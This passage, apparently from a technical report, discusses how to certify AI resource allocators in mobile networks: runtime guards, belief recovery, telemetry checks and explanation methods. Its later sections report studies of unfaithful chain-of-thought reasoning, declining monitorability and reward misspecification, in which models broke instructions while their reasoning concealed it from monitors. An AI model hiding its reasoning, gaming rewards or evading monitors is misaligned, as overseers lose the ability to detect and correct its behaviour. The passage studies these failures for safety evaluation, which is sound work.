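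A rule against one hazard can make another worse. A limit of 10 blocks per cycle slows the effect of a mistaken allocation, but it also delays extra capacity in an emergency. An ambulance slice at its floor of 20 blocks would need four cycles to reach 60, or four minutes if the allocator acts once a minute.

The backup is another weak point. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex guarantees safety only if the backup and the monitor themselves run correctly. If the backup is to keep the previous setting, that setting may be wrong once a mast has failed. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes reusing a decision that turned out safe in similar conditions, but this is little help in an emergency unlike any on record.

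In the worst emergencies, there may be no setting that meets every guarantee. A working cell can always meet floors expressed in blocks, as long as they don't add up to more than the total, but a block carries less data when the signal is weak. A floor expressed as a data rate specifies what users need, but the cell can't always deliver it. The xTRUCE guarantee assumes that a safe setting always exists, and Xia and colleagues kept only simulated networks in which the protected rates were achievable. When Hussain and colleagues reduced the cell to 11 blocks, no method met both of their targets.

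The 50-block cell in the martingale example would have the same problem after an accident. With all ten urgent users active, their slice would need 28 blocks just to keep up on average. The broadband slice's floor is 25, so together they would need 53. If the broadband slice is carrying video from the scene, it isn't obvious which floor should be lowered.

### The reply from those who favour guards

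A supporter of guards can answer that bad telemetry, forgotten hazards and scarce capacity would defeat any method of certification. A certifier who reads an allocator's reasoning also needs to know which hazards to look for. A guard's rules are at least short enough to inspect, and engineers can add a rule after an incident and verify the program again. Unlike a record of tests on the allocator, the guard's certificate also remains valid when the supplier retrains the allocator, provided the guard's rules and assumptions still hold.

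The weak points have partial remedies. The guard can use different measurements from the allocator, such as connection attempts as well as block use. Its backup need not be simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification, and demonstrates the method on simulated robots and groups of F-16 aircraft. The operator and the emergency services can agree in advance which floor to relax first when floors conflict in an emergency, and engineers can build that order into the guard.

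A high floor also wastes little capacity on an ordinary day if it is a guaranteed minimum that other users can borrow when the urgent slice doesn't need it. The urgent slice in the martingale example uses fewer than 6 blocks on average, so permanently setting aside 28 would leave most of them idle.

These replies are strong for hazards that engineers can write down and measure, but weaker when safety depends on choosing well among permitted settings. In the motorway pile-up described earlier, a guard could have stopped the allocator from taking the paramedics' existing blocks, but none of its rules would have made the allocator look for spare capacity in another band.

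## Can a certifier check the information behind a decision?

A guard and the allocator it supervises both need accurate information about the network. A certifier can check that information without following the allocator's reasoning. The certifier can compare the allocator's estimate of the network's state with the actual state, and can check whether the data behind an action were current, complete and consistent when the action took effect. Both checks are easier than judging a written explanation.

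### Regaining a true picture

*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) defines a resilient system as one that has both epistemic and action resilience. A group of agents has epistemic resilience if it regains and keeps an accurate picture of its environment after a disturbance, and action resilience if it regains and keeps good policies.

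An agent's picture can be described as the set of possible worlds it has not ruled out. Suppose two masts, A and B, can each be working or down, so there are four possible worlds. An agent that monitors only A, and finds it working, is left with two worlds, one where both masts work and one where only A does. The agent knows that A is working, because that is true in both remaining worlds, but it doesn't know about B. If another agent reports that B is down, only one world remains. "Everyone knows that B is down" is true once every agent has ruled out all the worlds in which B works, so it is false if even one agent has an outdated picture that still includes such a world.

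Let $E$ stand for "everyone knows that B is down" and $O$ for "every agent is using a policy that is best for it in current conditions". After B fails, the specification requires

$$(\neg E)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,\alpha_1]}\;\mathcal{G}_{[0,\beta_1)}E \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\neg O)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,\alpha_2]}\;\mathcal{G}_{[0,\beta_2)}O$$

Here $\neg$ means "not", $\mathcal{U}$ means "until" and $\mathcal{G}$ means "throughout". The formula requires $E$ to be false until some moment within $\alpha_1$ steps, and then to stay true for at least $\beta_1$ steps. The same pattern applies to actions, with $\alpha_2$ and $\beta_2$. The designer chooses all four bounds. If the agents get the right belief, lose it and regain it for good before the deadline, they still fail.

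The soundness theorem states that if a run of the system satisfies both formulas, its recovery times are within the $\alpha$ bounds and its good periods last at least as long as the $\beta$ bounds. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it does not show that any particular allocator satisfies the formulas. A corollary is more useful in practice. Any violation must appear within

$$B=\max(\alpha_1+\beta_1,\ \alpha_2+\beta_2)$$

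steps of the disturbance, so a program can reach a verdict from a short stretch of the log.

Suppose the beliefs must recover within 10 seconds and last 60, and the actions must recover within 5 seconds and last 50.

| Time since mast B failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Every agent still believes that B is working |
| 4 s | One agent's traffic predictions have been wrong often enough to suggest a change |
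| 7 s | That agent has ruled out other explanations and tells the rest |
| 9 s | The last agent updates its picture, so everyone knows |
| 12 s | Every agent has adopted a good policy |
| 40 s | One agent accepts an old status message and again believes that B is working |

The beliefs became correct in time but stayed correct for only 31 seconds, so the system fails the test. At second 40, no setting has changed and no call has been lost, so a test of decisions would find nothing wrong. But the mistaken agent could do harm the next time it redirects traffic.

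The example also shows that the paper is ambiguous about when to start timing action recovery. Its definition measures from when the beliefs recover, which gives 3 seconds and a pass, but the formula in the theorem measures from when the mast fails, which gives 12 seconds and a failure. A certifier would have to resolve this before using the specification, although the checking window in this example is 70 seconds either way.

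### What the simulation measured

Alshammari and Bennis tested their approach on 12 agents that repeatedly chose among 16 actions, each with a noisy reward. This models problems such as choosing a channel when a strong source of interference may appear. At step 1,400 of 2,500, the average rewards changed abruptly and a different action became the best. Each possible world was a complete list of the 16 average rewards. In the less noisy of two settings, an agent flagged a possible change if its predictions missed by more than a set margin in at least 12 of the last 30 steps. It then gathered evidence until the evidence clearly favored one world over the others.

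In one version, the agents constantly pooled their statistics with their neighbours, while in the other they sent messages only when they inferred that the environment had changed. The baselines were conventional learners that gradually discount old rewards. With 12 agents, both belief-based versions recovered faster than the baselines, and the version that pooled statistics was the fastest. The paper shows these results as curves, but it gives figures for other group sizes in which the agents were connected in a ring.

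| Method | Steps to recover, 10 agents | Steps to recover, 300 agents | Messages, 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, each agent alone | 1,100 | 1,100 | None |
| Conventional, pooled statistics | 600 | 650 | 1.5 million |
| Belief-based, messages only after a change | 400 | 950 | 54,000 |
| Belief-based, pooled statistics | 160 | 150 | 1.6 million |

The run ended 1,100 steps after the change, so the agents in the first row may never have recovered. Sending few messages became slow in a large group because news had to travel up to 150 links around the ring. It took 950 steps, more than the 724 that the experiment's bounds allow for beliefs and actions together. A variant in which agents acted on their own evidence without waiting for the news needed only 410.

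These recovery times record when the average reward returned to its normal level, so they are better evidence of the agents' decisions than of their beliefs. The comparison also favours the belief-based agents, because they chose from a list of candidate worlds that included the true one, while the conventional learners had no such list. In a real network, the list might omit the fault that occurs.

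The run was also slightly too short for its own specification. Beliefs had up to 550 steps to recover, and the recovery then had to last 600 steps, so a full check could take 1,150 steps, 50 more than remained. A group that took all 550 steps to recover could not have shown that its recovery lasted long enough.

In the less noisy setting, agents that pooled their statistics sometimes all reacted to a change that had not happened, and their reward fell by 10% to 25% for 40 to 50 steps. Requiring more evidence made correct beliefs last longer but slowed recovery. An operator would face the same trade-off when deciding how quickly an allocator should treat a mast as failed.

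The method assumes that at least one agent detects each disturbance promptly, that disturbances are far enough apart, and that messages arrive reliably within one step. The last assumption is doubtful in a serious outage. In T-Mobile's 2020 outage, the engineers' management tools depended on the paths that had failed.

The specification is easier to reuse than the agents. A certifier can switch off a mast in a digital twin, then measure how long an allocator takes to form the right belief and how long it keeps that belief. This test works for any allocator that records its beliefs, whatever software it uses.

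### Finding the beliefs of a neural network

That requirement is hard for a neural network to meet because its internal state is a large set of unlabelled numbers. One solution is to keep the beliefs outside the network. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) adds a separate module that calculates the probability of each hidden state and gives the language model only those probabilities.

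Suppose a neighbouring mast is down 1% of the time. Its traffic reads zero in 99% of failures, but also in 2% of normal periods, such as quiet nights. A zero reading therefore raises the probability of a failure from 1% to 33%. Suppose phones also fail to move to that mast, which happens in 80% of failures and 1% of normal periods. If the two signs are otherwise independent, the probability rises to 98%. A certifier can compare each of these figures with the network's history. The certifier can also check whether the mast was down in about 98% of the cases where the module gave that probability.

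*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) builds the belief into the policy by replacing the opaque memory of a recurrent neural network with an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. A certifier can read both quantities, but they are learned in training, so the certifier would still have to test whether they match the state of the network the policy controls.

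If an allocator has neither feature, researchers can try to extract its beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as it moved through a small maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to recover the model's position, whether it had the key, and whether it had opened the door. They tested the probes on situations not used in training.

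| What the probe recovered | Before the model reasoned | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it had the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door was open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The probes became less accurate after the model reasoned, yet its actions became more consistent with the beliefs they recovered. Okcu and colleagues measured this with the belief-action gap,

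$$R=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_b[V(a)]-\mathbb{E}_b[V(a_{\text{chosen}})]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_b[V(a)]$ is the expected value of action $a$ if the belief $b$ is right. The gap is zero when the model picks the best action given its belief. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The measure is rough, because the researchers had to infer the values from the model's past choices, and the inferred values predicted only 45% of new actions when there were four to choose from.

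A probe may also detect a belief that has little influence on the action. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the model chose that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than after a random alteration of the same size. Other alterations might have worked better. A certifier can therefore use a successful probe to establish that the information was present, but needs a separate test to establish that the allocator used it.

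Asking the model what it believes takes less work, but the answers can mislead a certifier. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' internal beliefs were more accurate than the beliefs they stated, so an audit based on questions could fail an allocator that has accurate internal beliefs about the network. Such an audit could also pass a model that doesn't act on what it reports. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into it.

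### Beliefs that spread between agents

Auditing agents one at a time can miss errors that pass between them. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with load scored from 0 to 100. One agent has no load counter but confidently reports 70. A second agent's own counters suggest about 35, but after reading the first agent's message it reports 52. An audit can reject the 70 because nothing the first agent observes supports it. But the second agent does monitor load, so the audit may accept its 52 as a reading of its own data.

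The size of this blind spot follows from an identity:

$$\text{joint divergence}=\text{sum of the individual divergences}+\text{dependence between the messages}$$

Divergence here measures how far the agents' messages depart from what their observations would lead one to expect. Auditing each agent separately captures only the sum of the individual divergences, which misses part of the joint divergence. The paper estimated the missing part using five agents running Mistral 7B, a small language model. The audit missed 10% of the joint divergence when the agents did not communicate, 13% when they passed messages along a chain, and 23% when each read all the others' messages. The 10% arose because all five agents monitored a shared counter.

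Chergui and colleagues used the same model to produce the messages and to calculate what each agent should have said. This makes each divergence look smaller than it is, so an independent auditor would probably find a hidden share below 23%. A certifier can also look for the effect directly by running the same scenario with and without messages and comparing the agents' beliefs.

### Data that expire before the action

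Data that is correct when software chooses an action can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. A conventional program at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed this way in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an automated system that maintained the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on.

1. One program wrote plans listing the addresses to use, and several others installed them.
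2. Before installing a plan, each installer checked once that it was newer than the plan in use.
3. One installer passed this check and then met unusually long delays.
4. A second installer put a newer plan in place. The slow one then overwrote it with the old plan.
5. A clean-up process deleted the old plan because it was out of date, which removed every address for the service.

Customers could not make new connections to the database for nearly three hours, and failures in other services continued until the next afternoon. The slow installer's check was correct when it ran. Repeating it immediately before each change could have prevented the outage.

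*WirelessOpsAgent* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) introduces WirelessOptBench, a benchmark for this kind of failure. Its 600 episodes are based on problems from the WirelessBench collection described earlier, with 200 each on radio calculations, network slicing and moving users between cells. Each problem's correct answer stays fixed, but the telemetry may be stale, missing, contradictory or in an unexpected format. The system has to answer the problem and decide whether it is safe to act on the answer.

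| Action | When it is correct | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | Nothing in the data stands in the way | 200 |
| Hold | Required data are out of date or in an unknown format | 100 |
| Retry | A required source is temporarily unavailable | 100 |
| Escalate to a person | Sources disagree materially, a format is ambiguous, or separate faults coincide | 200 |

A system that always applied its answer would be right in only a third of the episodes, and one that always refused would never do anything useful.

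### Five checks and a record

Lu and colleagues also built an agent, WirelessOpsAgent, that runs five checks on every figure a proposed action depends on. A figure is valid only if it passes all five.

| Check | Example of a failure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Name and format | "Channel quality index" instead of "channel quality indicator" | Rename it |
| Unit | Gigabits where the plan expects megabits | Convert it |
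| Source | No record of where the figure came from | Find a recorded source |
| Freshness | A reading older than its limit | Use a current second source, or wait |
| Conflict | Two trusted sources report different bandwidths | Ask a person |

A figure's age is the time since its measurement, and a calculated figure is as old as its oldest input. Suppose an allocator has just calculated a phone's data rate from a bandwidth reading 2 seconds old and a signal reading 70 seconds old. The result counts as 70 seconds old, so if the limit is 60 seconds, the allocator may not act on it. Without this rule, recalculating a figure would make stale data look new.

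The agent works in five steps. It first copies the telemetry, with the unit, source and time of each reading, into a ledger that later steps cannot alter. The language model then proposes an answer, an action and, if needed, a plan. A monitor links each figure in the proposal to the ledger and runs the checks. If a figure fails, the agent tries to repair it, along with anything calculated from it, and runs the checks again. Finally, a component called the governor applies a fixed list of rules to choose the action.

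The agent also writes an authorization record, which lists the sources it used, those it rejected, the result of each check, any repairs and any remaining risks. This provenance record traces each figure back to its origin. An auditor can use it to replay the decision and can compare the record with the ledger. It contains far more than the logs the AI Act would require of a high-risk network allocator.

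### How much safer was it?

The benchmark's main safety measure is the share of all 600 episodes in which a system acted despite a serious fault in its data or its plan. Another measure, safe-action recall, is the share of the 200 "apply" episodes in which the system carried out a complete, workable plan with no violation. Lu and colleagues compared their agent with three other methods on each of three language models.

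| Language model | Unsafe execution, safest rival | Unsafe execution, WirelessOpsAgent | Safe-action recall, best rival | Safe-action recall, WirelessOpsAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18.7% | 7.8% | 25.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 17.2% | 22.0% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 66.0% |

Bad data explains only part of the fall from 82.2% to 10.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rival's 82.2% represents unsafe executions in about 493 episodes, but the data should have blocked action in only 400. So in at least 93 episodes, acting was the right choice, and the benchmark counted the execution as unsafe for another reason, such as an unworkable plan.

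With Claude as the model, WirelessOpsAgent would have acted in 357 of the 400 episodes where it should not have, had it followed the model's initial proposals. After the checks and repairs, it acted in none of them, and it still acted in 194 of the 200 episodes where it should have. All 62 of its "unsafe" executions were among those 194.

Some of the 62 were probably safe too, because the scorer treated harmless differences between sources as serious conflicts. Lu and colleagues found this flaw after finalizing the evaluation rules. On GPT-5.4-mini, the scorer wrongly marked 39 of 40 correct decisions to act as unsafe, and these 39 were among the agent's 47 recorded unsafe executions with that model. The researchers kept the original scores and advised readers not to draw conclusions about conflicts from those episodes. Without the conflict episodes, the agent made 8 unsafe executions in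 480 episodes, and the safest rival made 89.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the agent one at a time, using GPT-5.4-mini.

| Version | Unsafe execution | Safe-action recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.8% | 72.5% |
| No monitor | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| No governor | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| No conflict or freshness checks | 35.5% | 72.5% |
| No repair of plans and answers | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| No conversion of names and units | 15.7% | 72.5% |

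Removing the governor was as harmful as removing the monitor, since detecting a problem does not help if the system can act anyway. Removing the repairs eliminated about two thirds of the useful actions, so an operator that installed only the checks might soon feel pressure to switch them off.

The agent's choice of action scored 97.5% on Claude, but its governor follows nearly the same rules that Lu and colleagues used to label the correct actions. The result therefore shows that fixed rules can enforce a data-quality policy that language models often break, even when given the same definitions of the actions. It doesn't show that the policy suits a real network. The faults were artificial, so their frequencies don't indicate how often live telemetry goes wrong.

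### When the labels are wrong

All five checks depend on accurate metadata. Lu and colleagues assume that the telemetry's timestamps, units and source labels are correct. A router with a faulty clock could label an hour-old reading as new, and the reading would still pass.

Errors that ordinary checks miss are common in at least one large network. In *CrossCheck*, Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues (2026) examined every major outage over five years in a cloud provider's wide-area network, which connects its data centres. Incorrect inputs to the software that chooses routes caused more than a third of these outages. In one case, a faulty update produced a map that lacked roughly a third of the available capacity. The software checked only that the map was not empty and that no region was missing entirely. It then chose the best possible routes for that map, which caused congestion.

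CrossCheck looks for such errors by comparing measurements that should agree. Suppose a router reports sending 8 gigabits per second along a link, the router at the other end reports receiving 8, and the traffic forecast implies only 5. The two routers' measurements match, so the forecast is probably wrong. If one router's counter conflicts with all the related measurements, the counter is more likely to be wrong.

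Krentsel and colleagues ran CrossCheck for four weeks alongside the live network, without letting it intervene. It caught the only known case of bad inputs and raised no false alarms. One case is weak evidence, but in simulation CrossCheck also detected every traffic forecast that was wrong by 5% or more. In these simulations it raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of router readings were missing or corrupt. A mobile operator could compare the data its core network sends to a mast with the data the mast reports receiving. The radio link from the mast to each phone probably has fewer independent measurements to compare.

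### Sound data and a wrong conclusion

An accurate, current measurement can still support the wrong action. In the signalling storm, the figure for block use was accurate, and a provenance record could have listed it as valid support for switching off the carrier. The connection counters would not have conflicted with that figure, because they measure something else. Designers could require the allocator to check both measurements, but only if they knew beforehand that both mattered.

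The same gap appears in the benchmark. With GPT-5.4-mini, the answers behind the executions that Lu and colleagues counted as safe scored about 0.88 out of 1 on average, so some well-supported actions were based on answers that were partly or wholly wrong.

In a simulated storm, a certifier could expose the error by comparing the agent's beliefs with the truth, because the simulator records the state of the cell. In a live network, the true state may become clear only after the damage. A bad rule can also produce a run of true beliefs. For example, an agent might conclude that a mast has failed whenever its traffic reads zero. In daytime tests, every belief would be true and every reading valid. At three in the morning, the agent would mistake a quiet mast for a broken one and redirect capacity to cover for it. To find the rule before it causes this mistake, a certifier would need evidence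 of how the agent reaches its conclusions, and the agent's written reasoning is the obvious place to look.

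## Do explanations and written reasoning show how a decision was made?

In the signalling storm, the anomaly-detection agent recommended switching off a carrier because only 2% of the cell's blocks were in use. A certifier could ask whether this explanation accurately describes why the model made the recommendation, whether it is correct about the network, and whether it would help a reviewer catch the mistake. Low block use did produce the recommendation, so the explanation is faithful, but the cell was overloaded, not idle. An engineer who knew that storms empty the data channels might have checked the connection counters, while another might have found the explanation convincing and approved the change.

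### Scoring each input

Attribution methods give each input a score for how much it influenced an output. The best known is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose an allocator sets the ambulance slice's reserve from two measurements:

| Data waiting | Active users | Blocks reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 10 |
| High | Usual | 16 |
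| Usual | High | 12 |
| High | High | 30 |

Both measurements are now high, so the allocator reserves 30 blocks, 20 more than usual. Raising the waiting data first adds 6 blocks, and raising the number of users then adds 14. In the opposite order, the users add 2 and the data adds 18. SHAP averages the two orders, so the waiting data scores 12 and the users score 8, which together account for the 20 extra blocks. For $n$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is

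$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ runs over every group of the other inputs, and $f(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their current values and the rest have their usual ones.

Calculating exact SHAP scores takes four runs of the model for two inputs but more than a million for 20, so in practice SHAP relies on samples. The scores also depend on what counts as "usual". If the usual case is an evening when the allocator already reserves 28 blocks, the scores explain only the 2 extra blocks. They cannot show whether 30 was the right number to reserve.

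Attribution could still have exposed the agent's weakness during the storm. If the connection counters had received attribution scores near zero while their values were rising sharply, an engineer would have learned that the agent was ignoring them.

### What explanations of Open RAN allocators revealed

*EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) tried SHAP on reinforcement-learning agents that set block shares and scheduling rules for three slices. SHAP could score only the nine numbers the agents received, not the 90 network measurements that another neural network had compressed into them. SHAP also took 26 hours to explain a 30-minute experiment with four or more users. Decision trees are easy to read but were too inaccurate to use instead, predicting the agents' actions correctly only 19% to 59% of the time.

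EXPLORA instead builds a graph of the agent's actions, recording what happened to the network after each one and which action came next. It produced explanations in 2.3 seconds on average. Unexpectedly, throughput tended to fall when one agent trained to favour it changed the slices' blocks but kept their scheduling rules. Such a graph is useful for troubleshooting, but it describes the consequences of the agent's actions, not what caused the agent to choose them.

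Two later systems by an overlapping group translate measurements and actions into short logical statements, such as "throughput rose to a high level". Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) used the first, *SymbXRL*, to compare an agent trained to favour the low-latency slice with one trained to favour broadband. The low-latency agent was only slightly better at keeping that slice's queue short, which suggests that changing the reward weights had not achieved what the designers wanted. *SymbXRL* assessed its explanations for compactness and clarity, neither of which shows that an explanation is true.

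In *SIA*, Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) cut the delay to 0.65 milliseconds per explanation and found two design flaws. Finding such flaws helps engineers whether or not the scores are faithful. A scheduling agent's reward measured fairness from running totals, so individual decisions eventually had little effect on the fairness score, and the agent neglected the interference it was causing. A video-streaming agent received forecasts for one measurement but only history for another, and had apparently learned to read the two timelines as if they matched. Correcting this raised the average video bitrate to 9% above that of an agent with no forecasts.

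SIA is fast because it looks up past behaviour and doesn't need to rerun the model. Its score for measurement $k$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_k\,\|\,\bar P)\times\delta$$

Here $P_k$ is how often the agent has taken each action when that measurement was in its current category, and $\bar P$ is the average of these frequencies over all measurements. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much $P_k$ and $\bar P$ differ, and $\delta$ reduces the score if the agent's action differs from the most likely action under $P_k$.

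Scoring measurements by how well they match an agent's past actions can mislead a certifier when the measurements normally move together. Suppose block use and connection attempts rise and fall together on ordinary days, and the agent has learned to ignore connection attempts. Its past actions will match both measurements equally well, so both will get similar scores. A certifier might wrongly conclude that the agent would react to a surge in connection attempts.

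### Do the scores reflect what the model learned?

One test of an attribution method is to scramble the model's learned parameters and recalculate the inputs' scores. If the scores reflect what the model learned, the ranking of the inputs should change a lot. *FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a slice allocator with three agents. The rank correlations between the original and scrambled versions were 0.80, 0.72 and 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. The scores therefore depended heavily on something other than the learned behaviour, and the paper treats them only as descriptive.

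The highest-scoring input in FAROS was a risk estimate calculated from two other inputs, the blocks granted and the coding rate of the radio signal. The division of credit among the three was therefore partly arbitrary.

In *XAI-on-RAN*, Basaran and Dressler (2025) measured fidelity, which is how closely a simple formula based on the scores reproduces the model's output for similar inputs. Their preferred method combines attention weights, which the model already calculates to weight its inputs, with integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to an input as that input moves from a baseline to its current value. The combination beat SHAP in 99% of time windows and attention alone in 93%, but the paper's text and table disagree on which of those two came second. The model they explained only predicted throughput, so the result may not carry over to an allocator.

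An operator can avoid the problem if a readable rule works well enough. In the FAROS simulation, a fixed rule restored service within ten steps in 97.6% of risky cases, compared with 90.6% for the learned system. The rule had an advantage because its thresholds matched the simulator's own equations, but the comparison is still a reason to test simple rules before trying to explain a neural network.

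### Testing written reasoning

A language-model agent usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What may be wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
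| Writing helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes as expected |
| The exact wording carries information that a reader cannot see | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance falls |

The cue test is the most common. For a network agent, it could work like this:

1. Ask the agent several times whether a cell can spare a carrier. It consistently answers no.
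2. Ask again, after adding a note that the shift manager thinks the cell is idle.
3. If the agent now answers yes, the note has probably changed its answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the note.

If the note changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 25 of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. In the other 75 cases, an auditor would read an apparently technical argument for switching off the carrier, with no sign that the manager's opinion had changed the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic found faithfulness rates this low for some kinds of cue when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

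Later tests on open models gave higher rates, but the models mentioned the cue far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and in its final answers in none. An operator that keeps only the agent's closing explanation could therefore lose the most informative part of the record. The faithfulness rate also depends on the scoring method. Across all the models, it was 69.7% under one automated method and 82.6% under another. The two methods differed most on cues that invite the model to agree with somebody.

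A cue's influence may be easier to detect in a model's internal activity than in its written reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin examined this activity with probes like those described earlier. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted its use of a cue as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning did. Probes applied afterwards did better. This method needs access to the model's internals, which an operator that rents a model from a supplier doesn't usually have.

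### What is known about current models

OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well an outside monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. It is related to faithfulness but not the same, because written reasoning can omit much of the computation and still reveal a dangerous plan.

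OpenAI based this finding largely on adversarial tests, in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence of reasoning hidden within ordinary text. Astra also broke fewer safety and security restrictions overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its internal audits show that unfaithful reasoning becomes less common as its models improve.

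Part of the decline at OpenAI occurred because Astra can complete many more tasks without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, much of the work has to appear in the text. This suggests that an agent's written reasoning would be more informative about a long fault diagnosis than about a quick decision to switch off an apparently idle carrier, which was the dangerous decision in the storm.

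Certifiers also have little to compare. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results for all three kinds of unfaithfulness, and those that publish some use different methods. Developers also often withhold the raw reasoning, partly because competitors could train models on it. An operator that receives only a summary cannot repeat the tests. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to the raw reasoning.

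Some evidence supports models' explanations. Davies and Bearman cite an outside evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, which found that models' explanations of their own behaviour help to predict what they do. They also report OpenAI's view that its monitor, if it had been running, would probably have caught the agents behind a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

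### When training rewards the wrong thing

Training can weaken the link between reasoning and answer even if nobody tries to hide anything. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded only answers that exceeded it. These models broke their instructions in 87% of runs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the right reward.

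A second language model then read the reasoning to judge whether the first was following its instructions, and flagged only 18% of the runs that broke them. In the word-limit task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, but the answers could be three times too long.

Network agents could develop the same fault. The vehicle-slicing allocator described earlier had a reward based on five-minute averages, which could hide many late messages. A language-model agent trained on that reward might write at length about protecting vehicles while reducing their margin. The experiment is an extreme case because its rewards directly opposed the instructions, whereas a real reward would more often be slightly wrong. The monitor also received only the reasoning, not the answers. A word count would have caught every overlong answer, so where engineers know what to measure, checking the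 output can be far more reliable than reading the reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the fault in advance. A language model examined training examples and wrote a description of what the reward seemed to favour. Training with that description in the prompt led the models to mention the real reward in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

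### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation doesn't help if the reviewer accepts every answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. However, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance among people solving mazes when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

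None of these participants were running a network, but the maze result suggests it would be sensible to show engineers measurements they can check. For example, reporting "Block use is 2% and connection attempts are 40 times normal" instead of "The cell is idle" would give an engineer something to verify and make the contradiction easy to see.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, a tool in a power-grid control room that presents evidence for and against several possible actions. An operator who has to choose among options may think harder than one who can only accept or reject a single recommendation. The paper presents this as a way to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, but reports no experiment that measures the effect.

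Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) describes an energy-saving agent deployed in a customer's network. Engineers used SHAP to check the model before deployment, and afterwards used summaries of its behaviour, for example that it activates an antenna when throughput on a certain frequency layer is low. Ericsson says the explanations established the customer's trust in moving from simulation to the live network. But trust is a poor measure of success, because a convincing false explanation would also create it.

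A better measure is how many planted errors reviewers catch. Suppose engineers review 200 proposed changes, 20 of them harmful, with these invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes rejected | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Sound changes approved | 162 of 180 | 176 of 180 |
| Correct decisions overall | 87% | 92% |

The explanations improve overall accuracy, but 12 harmful changes get through instead of 8. A certifier of an emergency network would need the number of harmful changes in the first row, which a supplier could leave out by reporting only the overall accuracy in the last row.

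### What a fast allocator can record instead

Language models write too slowly for the faster control loops. Jabbari and colleagues rule them out for explaining near-real-time control, both because of this delay and because the models may invent explanations. Attribution methods are faster, but their speed varies greatly.

| Method | Model explained | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Throughput predictor | 0.6 ms |
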